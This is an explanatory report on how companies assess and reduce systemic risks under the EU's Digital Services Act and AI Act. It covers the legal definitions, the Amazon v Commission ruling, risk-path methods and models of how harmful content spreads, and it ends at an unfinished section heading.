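# Assessing and Reducing Systemic Risks from Online Platforms and General-Purpose AI: Methods and Their Uncertainties

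## What a systemic risk assessment is and who must make one

A systemic risk assessment is a company's documented study of how its online service or AI model could harm a large part of society. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires one from the largest online platforms and search engines. Its AI Act of 2024 places a similar duty on makers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and other firms can build them into many products. Both laws also require companies to reduce the risks they find. Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether a risk must spread through connections between people or systems to count as systemic, and the question has reached the courts.

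OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, falls under both laws. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the DSA. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the resulting duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The AI Act applies to the models that write ChatGPT's answers. In July 2025 the independent experts who drafted the EU's voluntary code for the most advanced models named OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the code.

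The label "search engine" matters because much of what people do with ChatGPT is not search. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly EU users for the search function alone, according to Southern's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). That is about three and a half times the threshold for the DSA's strictest duties. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering ChatGPT's retrieval function but not its chat function, and adds that the label "platform" would have given OpenAI a liability shield. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are less sure what the designation covers. A provider must also assess the "related systems" of its service, and they see a case for treating the chat function as one. If regulators accept that, OpenAI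 will also have to assess conversations that don't involve web search.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

A service comes under these duties when it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and the Commission designates it. The threshold corresponds to a tenth of the EU's population, according to the *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) from the European Board for Digital Services, where the Commission and national regulators coordinate. Under the Council of the European Union's text of the DSA, providers should count each person once where possible, however many apps or web addresses that person uses. A search engine's users are the people who view information on it, not the owners of the websites it lists. Providers need not track individuals to get the figure right, so the user count is the provider's own estimate.

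Article 34 obliges the provider to assess systemic risks that stem from the design of its service, from the way it functions or from the use people make of it. The DSA contains no definition of "systemic risk". It has a list instead, and every assessment must include these four groups:

- the spread of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, illegal hate speech or offers of counterfeit goods;
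- harm to fundamental rights, among them privacy, freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, as well as gender-based violence.

Lawful material can matter too, for instance when a coordinated campaign spreads false claims about a disease.

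The provider must then assess how the things it controls contribute to these risks. Article 34 names five: recommender systems (the software that picks what each user sees) and other algorithms, content moderation, the terms of use and their enforcement, advertising, and data handling. The assessment must also cover deliberate manipulation, for example through fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe only weeks before the designation.

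The first assessment is due four months after the Commission notifies the provider. The provider must then make another at least once a year, and before launching any function likely to have a critical effect on the risks.

Article 35 of the DSA requires providers to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" safeguards, which it calls mitigation measures. It lists eleven kinds, from changes to an interface or a recommender system to age checks and labels on manipulated images, and providers choose among them. They must give particular consideration to fundamental rights, since a measure that removes harmful posts may also remove lawful speech.

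Article 37 requires the provider to pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The fee may not depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same provider for more than ten years in a row. If the opinion is anything other than positive, the provider has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. Within three months of receiving the audit, the provider must publish the assessment, the safeguards, the audit and its response. It may remove confidential passages from the public version, but regulators receive the full text.

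Nineteen services published the first systemic risk assessment reports in late 2024, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025). Providers still had some choice in how they applied the four groups of risk. In its assessment of Facebook, Meta divided them into seven risks and added an eighth category, "deceptive and misleading", according to Bernard's *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (2024). The Commission can fine a provider that breaches these duties up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and it has already fined the shopping platform Temu.

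### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act does define the term. Article 3(65), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, describes a systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's maker through the firms that build on it to the people who use their products. This definition is in one respect much narrower than the DSA's list, because it covers only harms specific to high-impact capabilities. It excludes a harm that far weaker models could cause just as well, however many people that harm affects.

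Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission's *Recital 111* explains that high-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that the threshold uses computation because it is one approximation of how capable a model is. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission keeps a public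 list of models with systemic risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

The approximation may not hold for long. The experts who drafted the code assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or consider measures other than computation. A year later the figure in the Act was unchanged. Like the Act, the DSA uses a threshold to determine who must look for risks before any have been found. Its threshold of 45 million users has a similar weakness, because it measures a service's reach, not how dangerous it is.

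Once a model is in the class, Article 55 puts four duties on its provider. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article leaves open how to do the assessing. The Code of Practice of July 2025 fills that gap for companies that sign it, and its Safety and Security chapter sets out a cycle:

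1. The company identifies the risks that its model could pose, including some that the Code specifies for every signatory, and writes scenarios of how each could come about.
2. It analyses each risk. This involves gathering outside information, testing the model, modelling the route to harm, and estimating the probability and severity of the harm. It goes on monitoring the model after release.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has set in advance and a safety margin for what it may have got wrong.
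4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from the beginning. Until the risks are acceptable, it may not go ahead.

A signatory completes the full cycle at least before it places a model on the market, and sends the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, a report justifying its decision. The DSA requires no comparable decision about whether to proceed. But the signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the Code's strictness depends a good deal on how closely the AI Office examines them. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

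These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but companies had another year before enforcement, as Reuters reported in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). That year ended on 2 August 2026, when Euronews published *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*. The Commission can now demand information from model providers, evaluate their models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to RiskTemplate's *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations* (2026).

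### Where the two laws overlap

OpenAI may not have to assess much the same risks twice, once under the AI Act and once under the DSA. The AI Act's duties on model providers apply whether a model stands alone or is part of a product, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*. But when a model is embedded in a designated platform or search engine, the DSA's risk rules apply, and regulators should presume that the provider has met the corresponding duties of the AI Act, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118*. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

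This presumption may not save OpenAI much work. It appears in a recital, which guides how a law is interpreted but creates no rules. OpenAI also sells other companies access to its models, and the presumption does not cover uses outside ChatGPT. Some dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, have little to do with how a search engine ranks or spreads information. An assessor could include them under "public security" in the DSA's list, but Article 34 does not require the kind of model testing that would reveal them.

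Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Commission's AI Office alone enforces the AI Act for AI systems that are, or are part of, a designated platform or search engine. The Commission therefore has a leading role under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

### The vocabulary of risk

The AI Act treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and the DSA requires providers to consider both. The following example, including its numbers, is invented to show how these and a few other terms are related.

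Suppose that an AI search service has 50 million monthly users in the EU, and that it sometimes gives a dangerously high dose for a common painkiller. The wrong answer is the *hazard*, the thing that can do harm. *Exposure* is a person's contact with it. If 2% of users ask about the painkiller once a month, and one answer in a thousand is wrong, then 1,000 people a month see a wrong dose. *Probability* is how likely harm is to follow. Say that 5% of those who see the wrong dose take it and fall ill:

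50,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50 people a month

*Severity* is how bad the harm is. The DSA's recitals suggest asking how many people the harm could affect, whether it is irreversible and how hard it would be to put right. If 45 of the 50 people recover within days and five have lasting liver damage, the five may deserve more attention than the 45. A *risk path* is the whole chain from the way the service composes its answers to the liver damage.

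Now the company adds a filter that compares doses with a medicines database and stops 80% of the wrong answers. The *inherent risk*, before safeguards, is 50 illnesses a month, and the *residual risk*, with the filter in place, is 10. Once a service is running, its inherent risk is harder to know than its residual risk, because nobody observes the service without its safeguards.

In this example, probability is a frequency that the company could in principle count. Assessors have no such count for an event that has never happened, such as a large attack carried out with a model's help, so they have to estimate its probability from tests, scenarios and judgement.

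### Three sources of disagreement

Two competent assessors can study the same service and reach different conclusions, and the laws do little to prevent this. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, an article on the DSA, describes such assessments as "unknown territory for industry, academics, and regulators alike". Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it. How a disagreement between assessors could be settled depends on its cause.

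Sometimes the *numbers are uncertain*. Suppose the company tested its filter on 100 wrong answers and the filter stopped 80. With the usual 95% margin of error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%, which means between 6 and 15 illnesses a month. One assessor might report the middle of that range and another the top. Testing the filter on 10,000 wrong answers would bring their estimates together by narrowing the range to less than one illness a month.

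More testing of that kind does not help when the *model is uncertain*. "Model" here means a description of how the harm happens, not an AI model. The calculation above assumes that a wrong dose harms only the people who asked for it, but another assessor thinks those people pass it on. If each of the 200 people who still get the wrong answer forwards it to three others, who are just as likely to act on it, the residual risk is 40 illnesses a month instead of 10. Both assessors can accept every figure the company has measured, so choosing between them requires finding out whether people forward such answers.

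Assessors may also hold *different values about what counts as harm*. Suppose the filter blocks 20,000 correct answers a month along with the wrong ones. Both assessors accept that figure and agree that the filter prevents 40 illnesses. One regards the blocked answers as an inconvenience, while the other considers them a harm in their own right because people have lost lawful information about their health. The DSA gives the second assessor some support, since freedom of information is among the rights in Article 34. But it does not specify how many blocked answers outweigh one illness, and no measurement could determine that number.

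## Deciding what counts as systemic and which paths to harm to follow

Before measuring a risk, assessors have to decide whether to include it, which depends on what they mean by "systemic". A risk can be systemic in the sense that it could reach a large part of society, or in the sense that harm spreads through connections, so that one failure causes others or many parts fail together. A faulty phone charger in ten million homes is systemic only in the first sense, because a fire in one home does not cause a fire in the next town. A missed payment at one small bank that causes its lenders to miss theirs is systemic in the second sense, even while few people have noticed.

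The second sense comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces it to studies of the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others across the financial system. Carey quotes a well-known definition by the finance scholars Kaufman and Scott, in which the sign of a systemic breakdown is "co-movements (correlations) among most or all parts". Parts can move together because one failure causes the next or because the same shock hits all of them at once, and the difference matters a good deal for AI.

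### Amazon v Commission

Amazon relied on the financial meaning of systemic risk when it challenged its duties under the DSA. The Commission had designated Amazon's online shop a very large online platform in April 2023, after Amazon reported more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Amazon did not dispute the figure, but argued that the duties interfered with its freedom to conduct a business and could not serve their purpose because marketplaces do not cause the risks in question. The General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) also records its argument that marketplaces "do not constitute a 'system'" and so cannot give rise to systemic risks. Online shops lack the loans and payments that connect banks and allow one bank to bring down others.

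The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed the case (T-367/23) on 19 November 2025. Palumbo's *What makes a risk "systemic"?* explains how the court answered the argument from finance. In the court's view, scale and impact distinguish the systemic risks covered by the DSA from ordinary ones. Systemic risks are large enough to affect much of the EU's population and so harm society at large, whether or not marketplaces depend on one another.

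The judges did not find that Amazon's shop had caused any particular harm. They accepted that the duties are a costly interference with business freedom, but they gave the legislature wide discretion and would have struck the rule down only if it were "manifestly inappropriate". An assessor can therefore learn from the ruling what kind of risk to look for, but very little about how large Amazon's risks are.

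Palumbo concludes that connections now matter under the DSA only where they add to a risk's scale or impact, and welcomes the break with financial regulation. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, replies that the break is only partial. As in banking supervision, the law still singles out a few very large firms, requires them to act before harm occurs, and survives review because courts defer to the legislature on complex questions. Stanescu is right about the structure, but this similarity concerns how to supervise companies and doesn't change the assessor's task, which is to measure scale and impact as the court described. Amazon said it intended to appeal, according to AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025), so a higher court may revise the definition.

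The judgment also left open whether the four groups of risk in Article 34 are a complete list. Palumbo thinks they probably are, because the judges repeatedly referred to the risks listed there and never to any others. Stanescu answers that these may just have been the risks at issue in the case. Stanescu's reading is safer, because Amazon's challenge did not require the court to decide the point, and Article 34 requires assessments to "include" the four groups, which suggests that there could be others.

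The answer may matter less in practice than it seems, because the four groups are so broad. For example, the DSA does not mention climate damage, but Hacker and colleagues argue that it falls under public health and fundamental rights. A provider that wanted to leave climate damage out would still have to explain why those headings don't cover it.

### Spread along the value chain

The AI Act comes closer to the second meaning, because it requires that a systemic risk be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". Hacker and colleagues describe this as vertical spread, from a model to the products that other firms build on it, whereas the DSA deals with horizontal spread among users. Neither is quite contagion in the banking sense. If fifty products use the same biased model, they all have the same fault because they share the model, not because one product passed it to another.

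The Act also requires the risk to be "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If this means the *kind* of risk must be absent from weaker models, almost nothing qualifies, since older models can also mislead people or help a hacker. But almost everything qualifies if the most advanced models only need to have the capability behind the risk, such as writing text. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the Act to be that broad, but they conclude that it requires the risk to be markedly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Oddly, this means a model can lose its systemic status when a better one appears, although its own dangers have not changed.

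Their own proposal draws on definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. An assessor would look at four dimensions of a risk:

- how many people it could harm, and how widely;
- whether the harm to a group or institution exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals;
- whether anyone could reverse it;
- how far connections between systems make its course unpredictable.

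They also distinguish four levels at which such risks arise. Many services may rely on one model. Several models may fail in the same way because their makers trained them on similar data. A model may supply output to a platform that amplifies it, or become part of an institution such as the police.

### One hiring model, many employers

Suppose many employers screen job applicants with the same AI model. To use invented numbers, 200,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and the model wrongly rejects 5% of them at each employer. That makes 100,000 wrong rejections.

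If every employer uses a different system and the errors are unrelated, these rejections fall on about 80,000 people, and nearly all of them still get past at least eight of the ten employers. If all ten use one model that judges a person the same way every time, the rejections fall on only 10,000 people, who get past none. Real employers' rejections would overlap less, because employers set different requirements. But the assessment still depends heavily on the definition. An assessor who counts the people affected will report that the shared model is eight times better, even though it has shut 10,000 people out of work.

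| Meaning of "systemic" | What the assessor measures here | What the assessor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contagion, as Amazon argued | Whether one employer's rejection causes another's | Ten rejections with a common cause |
| Scale and impact, under the DSA | How many people in the EU lose interviews, and how badly it affects them | Repeated rejection of the same people, unless "impact" includes it |
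| The AI Act's definition | Whether the bias is greater in the most advanced models, how many products inherit it, and what it does to the EU market | An older model that is just as biased |
| The four dimensions of Hacker and colleagues | People affected, damage to whole groups, reversibility, and links between employers' systems | Where to draw the line, since the dimensions have no thresholds |

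The two laws also apply under different conditions. The DSA clearly lists discrimination as a systemic risk, but it covers this case only if the screening is part of a designated service, such as a very large job-seeking platform. The AI Act places the duty on the model's maker if the model is advanced enough.

Hacker and colleagues argue that large-scale discrimination meets the AI Act's definition of systemic risk because poor matching of workers to jobs harms the EU market, and some research finds that implicit bias grows with model size. They acknowledge other work finding that training can reduce explicit bias in larger models, so they add that people use advanced models in more places and trust them more. This last argument is weak because the definition requires a link to capabilities, which wide use doesn't establish. Thousands of employers could just as well choose a cheap older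 model.

The four dimensions handle the hiring case best, because they direct attention to the people whom every employer rejects. They are less useful for deciding which risks are not systemic. Hacker and colleagues apply them to discrimination, false statements by AI models and environmental damage, and find that all three can be systemic. The dimensions do exclude isolated errors, even serious ones, such as ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man was a child murderer. Assessors have to use their own judgement for cases between an isolated error and a fault that affects millions.

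### Who gets to decide

Griffin argues in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* that such judgements are political, because nobody can say what threatens "civic discourse" without a view of what good civic discourse is. The main example is disinformation, which Articles 34 and 35 never mention and the recitals give only as an illustration. Regulators and experts now treat it as one of the central systemic risks, a consensus Griffin attributes to years of work by a community of officials, academics, journalists and campaigners. Researchers still disagree about how common disinformation is, whether it changes votes and whether fact-checking helps.

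Some members of that community have far more influence than others. Companies hold the data that everyone else needs, and they can fund or admit the groups whose views suit them. Griffin also suspects that the language of risk favours small technical fixes over larger changes, because it makes a conflict of interests look like a problem for specialists. These concerns give an assessor a reason to record who put each risk on the list and what evidence they had, though they don't show that disinformation is harmless.

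*Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* (Palumbo, 2025) raises the constitutional objection. Under a line of case law that began with *Meroni v High Authority* in 1958, the EU legislature may delegate technical decisions but not political ones. A decision is political if it weighs conflicting interests and no court could review it against objective criteria. Palumbo argues that systemic risk management often involves political decisions. For example, a platform that demotes lawful posts to protect civic discourse is deciding, under the Commission's supervision, how far to restrict free expression.

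The objection is strongest for terms like "civic discourse", which have little settled legal meaning, and weaker for fundamental rights, on which there is plenty of case law. It also depends partly on whether the DSA can require platforms to restrict lawful content. Palumbo notes that no European court has confirmed that it can, though platforms already report restricting such content. The *Amazon* judgment does not settle the objection, because it upheld the legislature's choice to impose the duties, which is a separate question from whether the legislature handed too much of its own discretion to others.

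Carey criticises the AI Act for indefinitely putting off the decision about what counts as systemic. Both of its tests, the comparison with the most advanced models and the adjustable computing threshold, are based on models that already exist. Neither requires anyone to say which harms the law is meant to prevent. Carey expects the companies that build the models to decide this instead, and to favour risks they can quantify by technical means.

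There is still a good case for leaving the terms open. Palumbo reports that the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that open wording may be necessary to keep pace with changing circumstances, and that firms may need freedom to choose the measures that suit them best. One of Carey's own examples supports this. EU rules on mesh size in fishing nets let small fish escape to protect stocks, but scientists later came to think that catching the largest fish did more damage. A law that fixed today's list of AI risks could go wrong in the same way. Open terms are easier to defend when companies have to publish how they interpreted them, because others can then object.

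### Four named risks or a longer list

The Code of Practice for AI models combines a short list with an open one. Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over AI;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

It must also look for other risks in the areas named in the AI Act's definition, such as public health and fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies will put much effort into this search. Discrimination, for instance, is not one of the four risks, though it appears in the Code's appendices as something to consider.

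Carey cites a longer list by Uuk and colleagues, with thirteen main entries and fifty contributing factors. A company would run out of time and specialists if it tried to study all of these as closely as biological weapons, but if it stopped at four, it might never examine its hiring model. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) choose breadth over depth in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

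That seems right for a first pass, though not for the whole assessment. An assessor can go through a long list quickly, write down why each excluded risk was set aside, and study the rest in depth alongside the four. Without those written reasons, readers of the report can't tell a risk that nobody investigated from one that proved to be small.

### Drawing a path

Once a risk is on the list, the assessor has to describe how it would come about. Engineers have done this for decades with probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident down into steps and estimates how likely each step is. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power and chemical plants. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt it to AI by dividing every path into six elements. The hiring case can illustrate them, together with the evidence that each would need:

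1. The *source* is a property of the AI system, here the model's ability to rank CVs. The assessor needs to know which employers use the model, in which version and with what settings.
2. The *first hazard* arises directly from the source. Perhaps the model gives low scores to people who took several years off to care for a relative. Testers can check this with pairs of CVs that are identical apart from the gap.
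3. *Intermediate steps* carry the hazard further. Recruiters interview only the people at the top of the ranking. Employers' logs would show how often anyone opens a CV from lower down.
4. *Propagation operators* are the mechanisms that spread or enlarge the risk between steps. In this case the same low score recurs at one employer after another. To confirm it, somebody would have to match applicants' records across employers.
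5. The *last hazard* is the point just before harm: some carers find every large employer in their field closed to them. Job agencies or trade unions might have application histories that show this.
6. The *area of harm* is people's livelihoods, through lost income and long unemployment. The assessor would have to compare these carers with similar people who applied to employers that do not use the model.

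Drawing the path this way shows who holds the evidence. The model's maker can test for the first hazard and employers can check their own logs, but probably no one has the matched records for the fourth element, and whether the risk is systemic depends on that element. Where numbers are missing, Wisakanto and colleagues allow structured expert judgement or a purely verbal analysis, as long as the assessor documents the reasoning.

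Analysts can trace the path in either direction. An *event tree* runs forward from a starting event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the vendor has a 50% chance of finding the bias before release, and that recruiters re-read one rejected CV in five and correct any mistake. The branch on which both checks fail then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for each wrongly rejected applicant. The 0.8 has to be the recruiters' failure rate in cases where the vendor missed the bias. If recruiters also mark applicants down for career gaps, as the model does, they will correct fewer of those mistakes, and the branch's probability will be closer to 0.5.

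A *fault tree* works backward from a harm to its possible causes. The assessor might start with "a qualified person gets no interview anywhere" and ask what could cause it. The employers might all use one model, use different models trained on similar hiring records, or buy background checks from the same firm. An event tree that began with one particular model would show only the first of these causes, so drawing both kinds of tree is worthwhile.

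Neither kind of tree can show a feedback loop, in which a risk's effects feed back into its causes. For example, if employers train the next version of the model on the people they hired with this one, the training data will include few successful employees with career gaps, and the new version may mark such gaps down further. A *feedback diagram* shows this with arrows that lead back to where they started. It helps the assessor notice that a small bias could grow, but it does not show how fast, or whether something else will stop it. Wisakanto and colleagues include feedback mapping among the tools an assessor might use.

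For fundamental rights, an assessor can use a more guided method. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) turns the DSA's duty to assess effects on rights into a series of questions that runs in a web browser. The method's eight steps are to check that the DSA applies, describe the context, divide the platform into subsystems, identify the people affected, identify risks, assess them, write the report and draw a diagram.

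The core of the toolkit is a legal test taken from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each combination of subsystem, group of people and right, the assessor asks whether the subsystem interferes with the right. If it does, the assessor asks whether the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. On a job platform, the applicant ranking would be one subsystem and carers would be one group. The toolkit directs the assessor to identify what makes carers vulnerable in this situation, such as their dependence on a ranking they cannot see or challenge, rather than label them as vulnerable in general.

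The toolkit produces a record that an auditor can follow and dispute, but there is less evidence that it leads to better assessments. Experts gave feedback in three workshops. To compare how a regulator, a company and a campaign group would answer, Sekwenz and colleagues had an AI model play those roles, and they say that the result is not empirical evidence. They also warn that dividing a platform into subsystems may hide risks that come from interactions between them. The toolkit therefore suits the court's meaning of "systemic" better than the one based on connections. An assessor who used it for the hiring case would need to add the links between employers separately.

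### Why the list of paths is never complete

None of these methods can show that the assessor has found every path. Wisakanto and colleagues say it is impossible to list all the ways AI could cause harm. One reason is the number of combinations. If a system has 50 properties that might matter, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and harm may require a particular group of three. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors examine pairs, but rely on known and imagined threats for larger groups. The properties also change as companies update models and users find unplanned uses for them.

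Assessors can still search more widely. One technique is to imagine a single property at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. Another is to look separately for harm from failure and harm from success. A hiring model might fail by misreading foreign diplomas. It might also correctly infer from a CV that someone is ill, and an assessor who looked only for errors would miss that harm.

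A group that runs out of new ideas may still have missed some paths to harm. Comparing the lists of two separate teams gives a rough check, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If each team finds 20 paths and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40. The teams have found 30 different paths between them, so about ten remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all paths are equally easy to find. Two teams of engineers from the same company will tend to think of the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of missing paths too low.

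Consulting outsiders also helps because it brings in people who know different things. A carer who has applied for sixty jobs may notice a pattern that no single employer could see, and a recruiter may know that colleagues ignore the ranking on busy days. Outsiders can dispute what the company counts as harm. Recital 90 of the DSA provides for consulting affected groups and taking account of scientific research. However, outsiders cannot prove that the assessment is complete or give a reliable figure for how often something happens.

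The value of consultation depends on who takes part. Griffin points out that civil society organisations tend to represent educated professionals, and that some have far more money and time than others. A company that consults only groups it already knows may hear much the same list of paths to harm that it wrote itself. It can reduce that risk by paying less well-funded groups for their time and by publishing the paths they proposed, with its reasons for rejecting any of them.

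## Modelling how harm spreads among the users of a platform

Some harm spreads when users pass on what they see, such as a false cancer cure or a call to harass a stranger. The damage depends partly on how far the content travels. The painkiller example allowed for only one round of forwarding, but real posts can spread much further, so an assessor needs a model of how each round leads to the next.

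### Branching models

In a branching model, each share of a post leads on average to R further shares. If R is 0.5, a hundred shares lead to fifty more, those fifty to twenty-five, and so on until the sharing stops. The original post and all the shares that follow from it form a *cascade*. Counting the original as one share, the average size of a cascade when R is below 1 is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

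An R of 0.90 gives an average of 10 and an R of 0.95 gives 20, so an error of 0.05 in R doubles the forecast. An assessor who knows only that R lies between 0.85 and 0.95 has to report a range from 6.7 to 20, and the range widens quickly as R approaches 1.

Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) found in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* that Twitter cascades fit this model fairly well. They examined 7,736 cascades about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 39,547 cascades of tweets containing web links from October 2010. After the early rounds, R stayed roughly constant, as the model requires, at about 0.46 for the referendum and 0.90 for the links. But the original posts drew more shares than the formula assumes, partly because the data left out posts that nobody shared. The link sample also favoured links that had already spread widely. An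 assessor who estimates R from posts noticed because they went viral will probably overestimate it for other posts.

When R is above 1, the formula no longer works. A cascade either dies out early by chance or grows until it runs out of new people. Suppose R is 1.5, the number of further shares varies randomly around that average, and any user can reach any other. About 42% of posts then die out early, and about 58% of all users end up sharing each of the others. In simulations, *Information Cascades in Feed-based Networks of Users with Limited Attention* (2015) found the same division of cascades into small and very large ones. An average would describe neither group, so the assessor should separately report the chance that a post takes off and how far it would then spread.

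Averages can also mislead when R is below 1. With an R of 0.90 and the same random variation, about 41% of posts get no shares, yet the average cascade size is still 10 because a few cascades are very large. Early luck compounds because a post that happens to get five shares in the first round has five chances to continue. Audiences also vary greatly in size, and one share by an account with a million followers can revive a cascade that had nearly stopped. Statisticians call this kind of distribution of cascade sizes *heavy-tailed*.

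*Cascading Behavior in Large Blog Graphs* (2007) found that the probability of a cascade of n blog posts was roughly proportional to 1/n². Under that rule, cascades of 10 to 100 posts together contain about as many posts as cascades of 10,000 to 100,000. A random sample of a thousand cascades would probably include none of the larger cascades, so the assessor would miss a large part of the spread without noticing.

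### Who shared from whom

Outsiders also struggle to estimate R because platforms rarely reveal the route a post took. Twitter and Bluesky attribute every reshare to the original poster, even when the user resharing the post saw it through someone else, according to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024).

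How well a safeguard works can depend on whether people share from the original post or from one another. In a hypothetical example, an average cascade consists of a post and nine shares. If all nine people shared directly from the original, a measure that makes everyone 10% less likely to share reduces the average size from 10 to 9.1, a drop of 9%. If the shares came from a chain reaction in which each post or share led to an average of 0.90 further shares (R = 0.90), the same measure lowers R to 0.81 and the average size to about 5.3, a drop of 47%. In data that attribute every share to the original poster, every cascade looks like the first case.

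Researchers can try to reconstruct who reshared from whom, for example by assuming that people are more likely to reshare from accounts with many followers or from those that shared most recently. DeVerna and colleagues did this under nine sets of assumptions for more than 40,000 Twitter cascades and compared the results with an earlier reconstruction of the same cascades. For cascades of more than about a hundred users, the new reconstructions typically shared fewer than a fifth of their links with the earlier one. No public data show which version is right. Platforms know more, but if a user saw a post several times before sharing it, even they have to guess which viewing led to the share. Until better data exist, an assessor should repeat the forecast under several reconstructions and report how much it changes.

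### Threshold models

In a branching model, seeing a post once can be enough to make someone share it. This assumption suits a funny video better than a dangerous challenge or a harassment campaign, which people may join only after several friends have. *Threshold models* describe behaviour that spreads in this second way. The sociologist Mark Granovetter set them out in 1978, and Duncan Watts applied them to networks in 2002.

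One person's willingness to join in can determine whether abuse spreads through a group, as a variation on an example of Granovetter's shows. In a group chat of 100 pupils, one posts abuse about a classmate unprompted. A second will join in once one person has posted, a third once two have, and so on, until all 100 have joined. If the second pupil instead waits for two others, the abuse stops after the first message. Yet the two groups are almost identical, and no one could tell them apart from a survey of the pupils' average attitudes.

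*Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010) describes Watts's version, in which a person acts once the active share of their contacts exceeds a personal threshold, and then stays active. If everyone's threshold is 18%, someone with five contacts acts as soon as one of them has (20%), while someone with twenty contacts acts only after four have. In a random network where everyone has the same threshold, a single person can set off a very large cascade only if that threshold is below 1 divided by the average number of contacts, according to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014).

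The threshold model can reverse the branching model's prediction. If a platform's friend suggestions increase users' contacts from five to twenty, each share reaches more people, so a branching model predicts more spread. The threshold model may predict that the spread stops, because one active friend among twenty is too few to persuade anyone. Assessors who choose different models can therefore disagree about whether the same feature is dangerous, and measuring the number of contacts more precisely won't resolve the disagreement.

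Several other details affect the result:

- If thresholds vary from person to person, large cascades become possible under more conditions.
- Cascades also spread more easily in clustered networks, where a person's friends know one another, according to *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019). Friends who share friends can supply the second or third prompt that a hesitant person needs.
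- In simulated networks of 10,000 people, *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) found large cascades well inside the range where Watts's theory, which assumes an infinite network, predicts none.
- Some people act without any prompting, and mass adoption can come about in ways other than a sudden cascade from one person, as *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) points out.

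A platform records who follows whom, but not users' contacts at school or on other apps, and nobody can observe a threshold directly. A threshold model is therefore more useful for finding which facts would change the result than for forecasting how many people will join.

### The recommender loop

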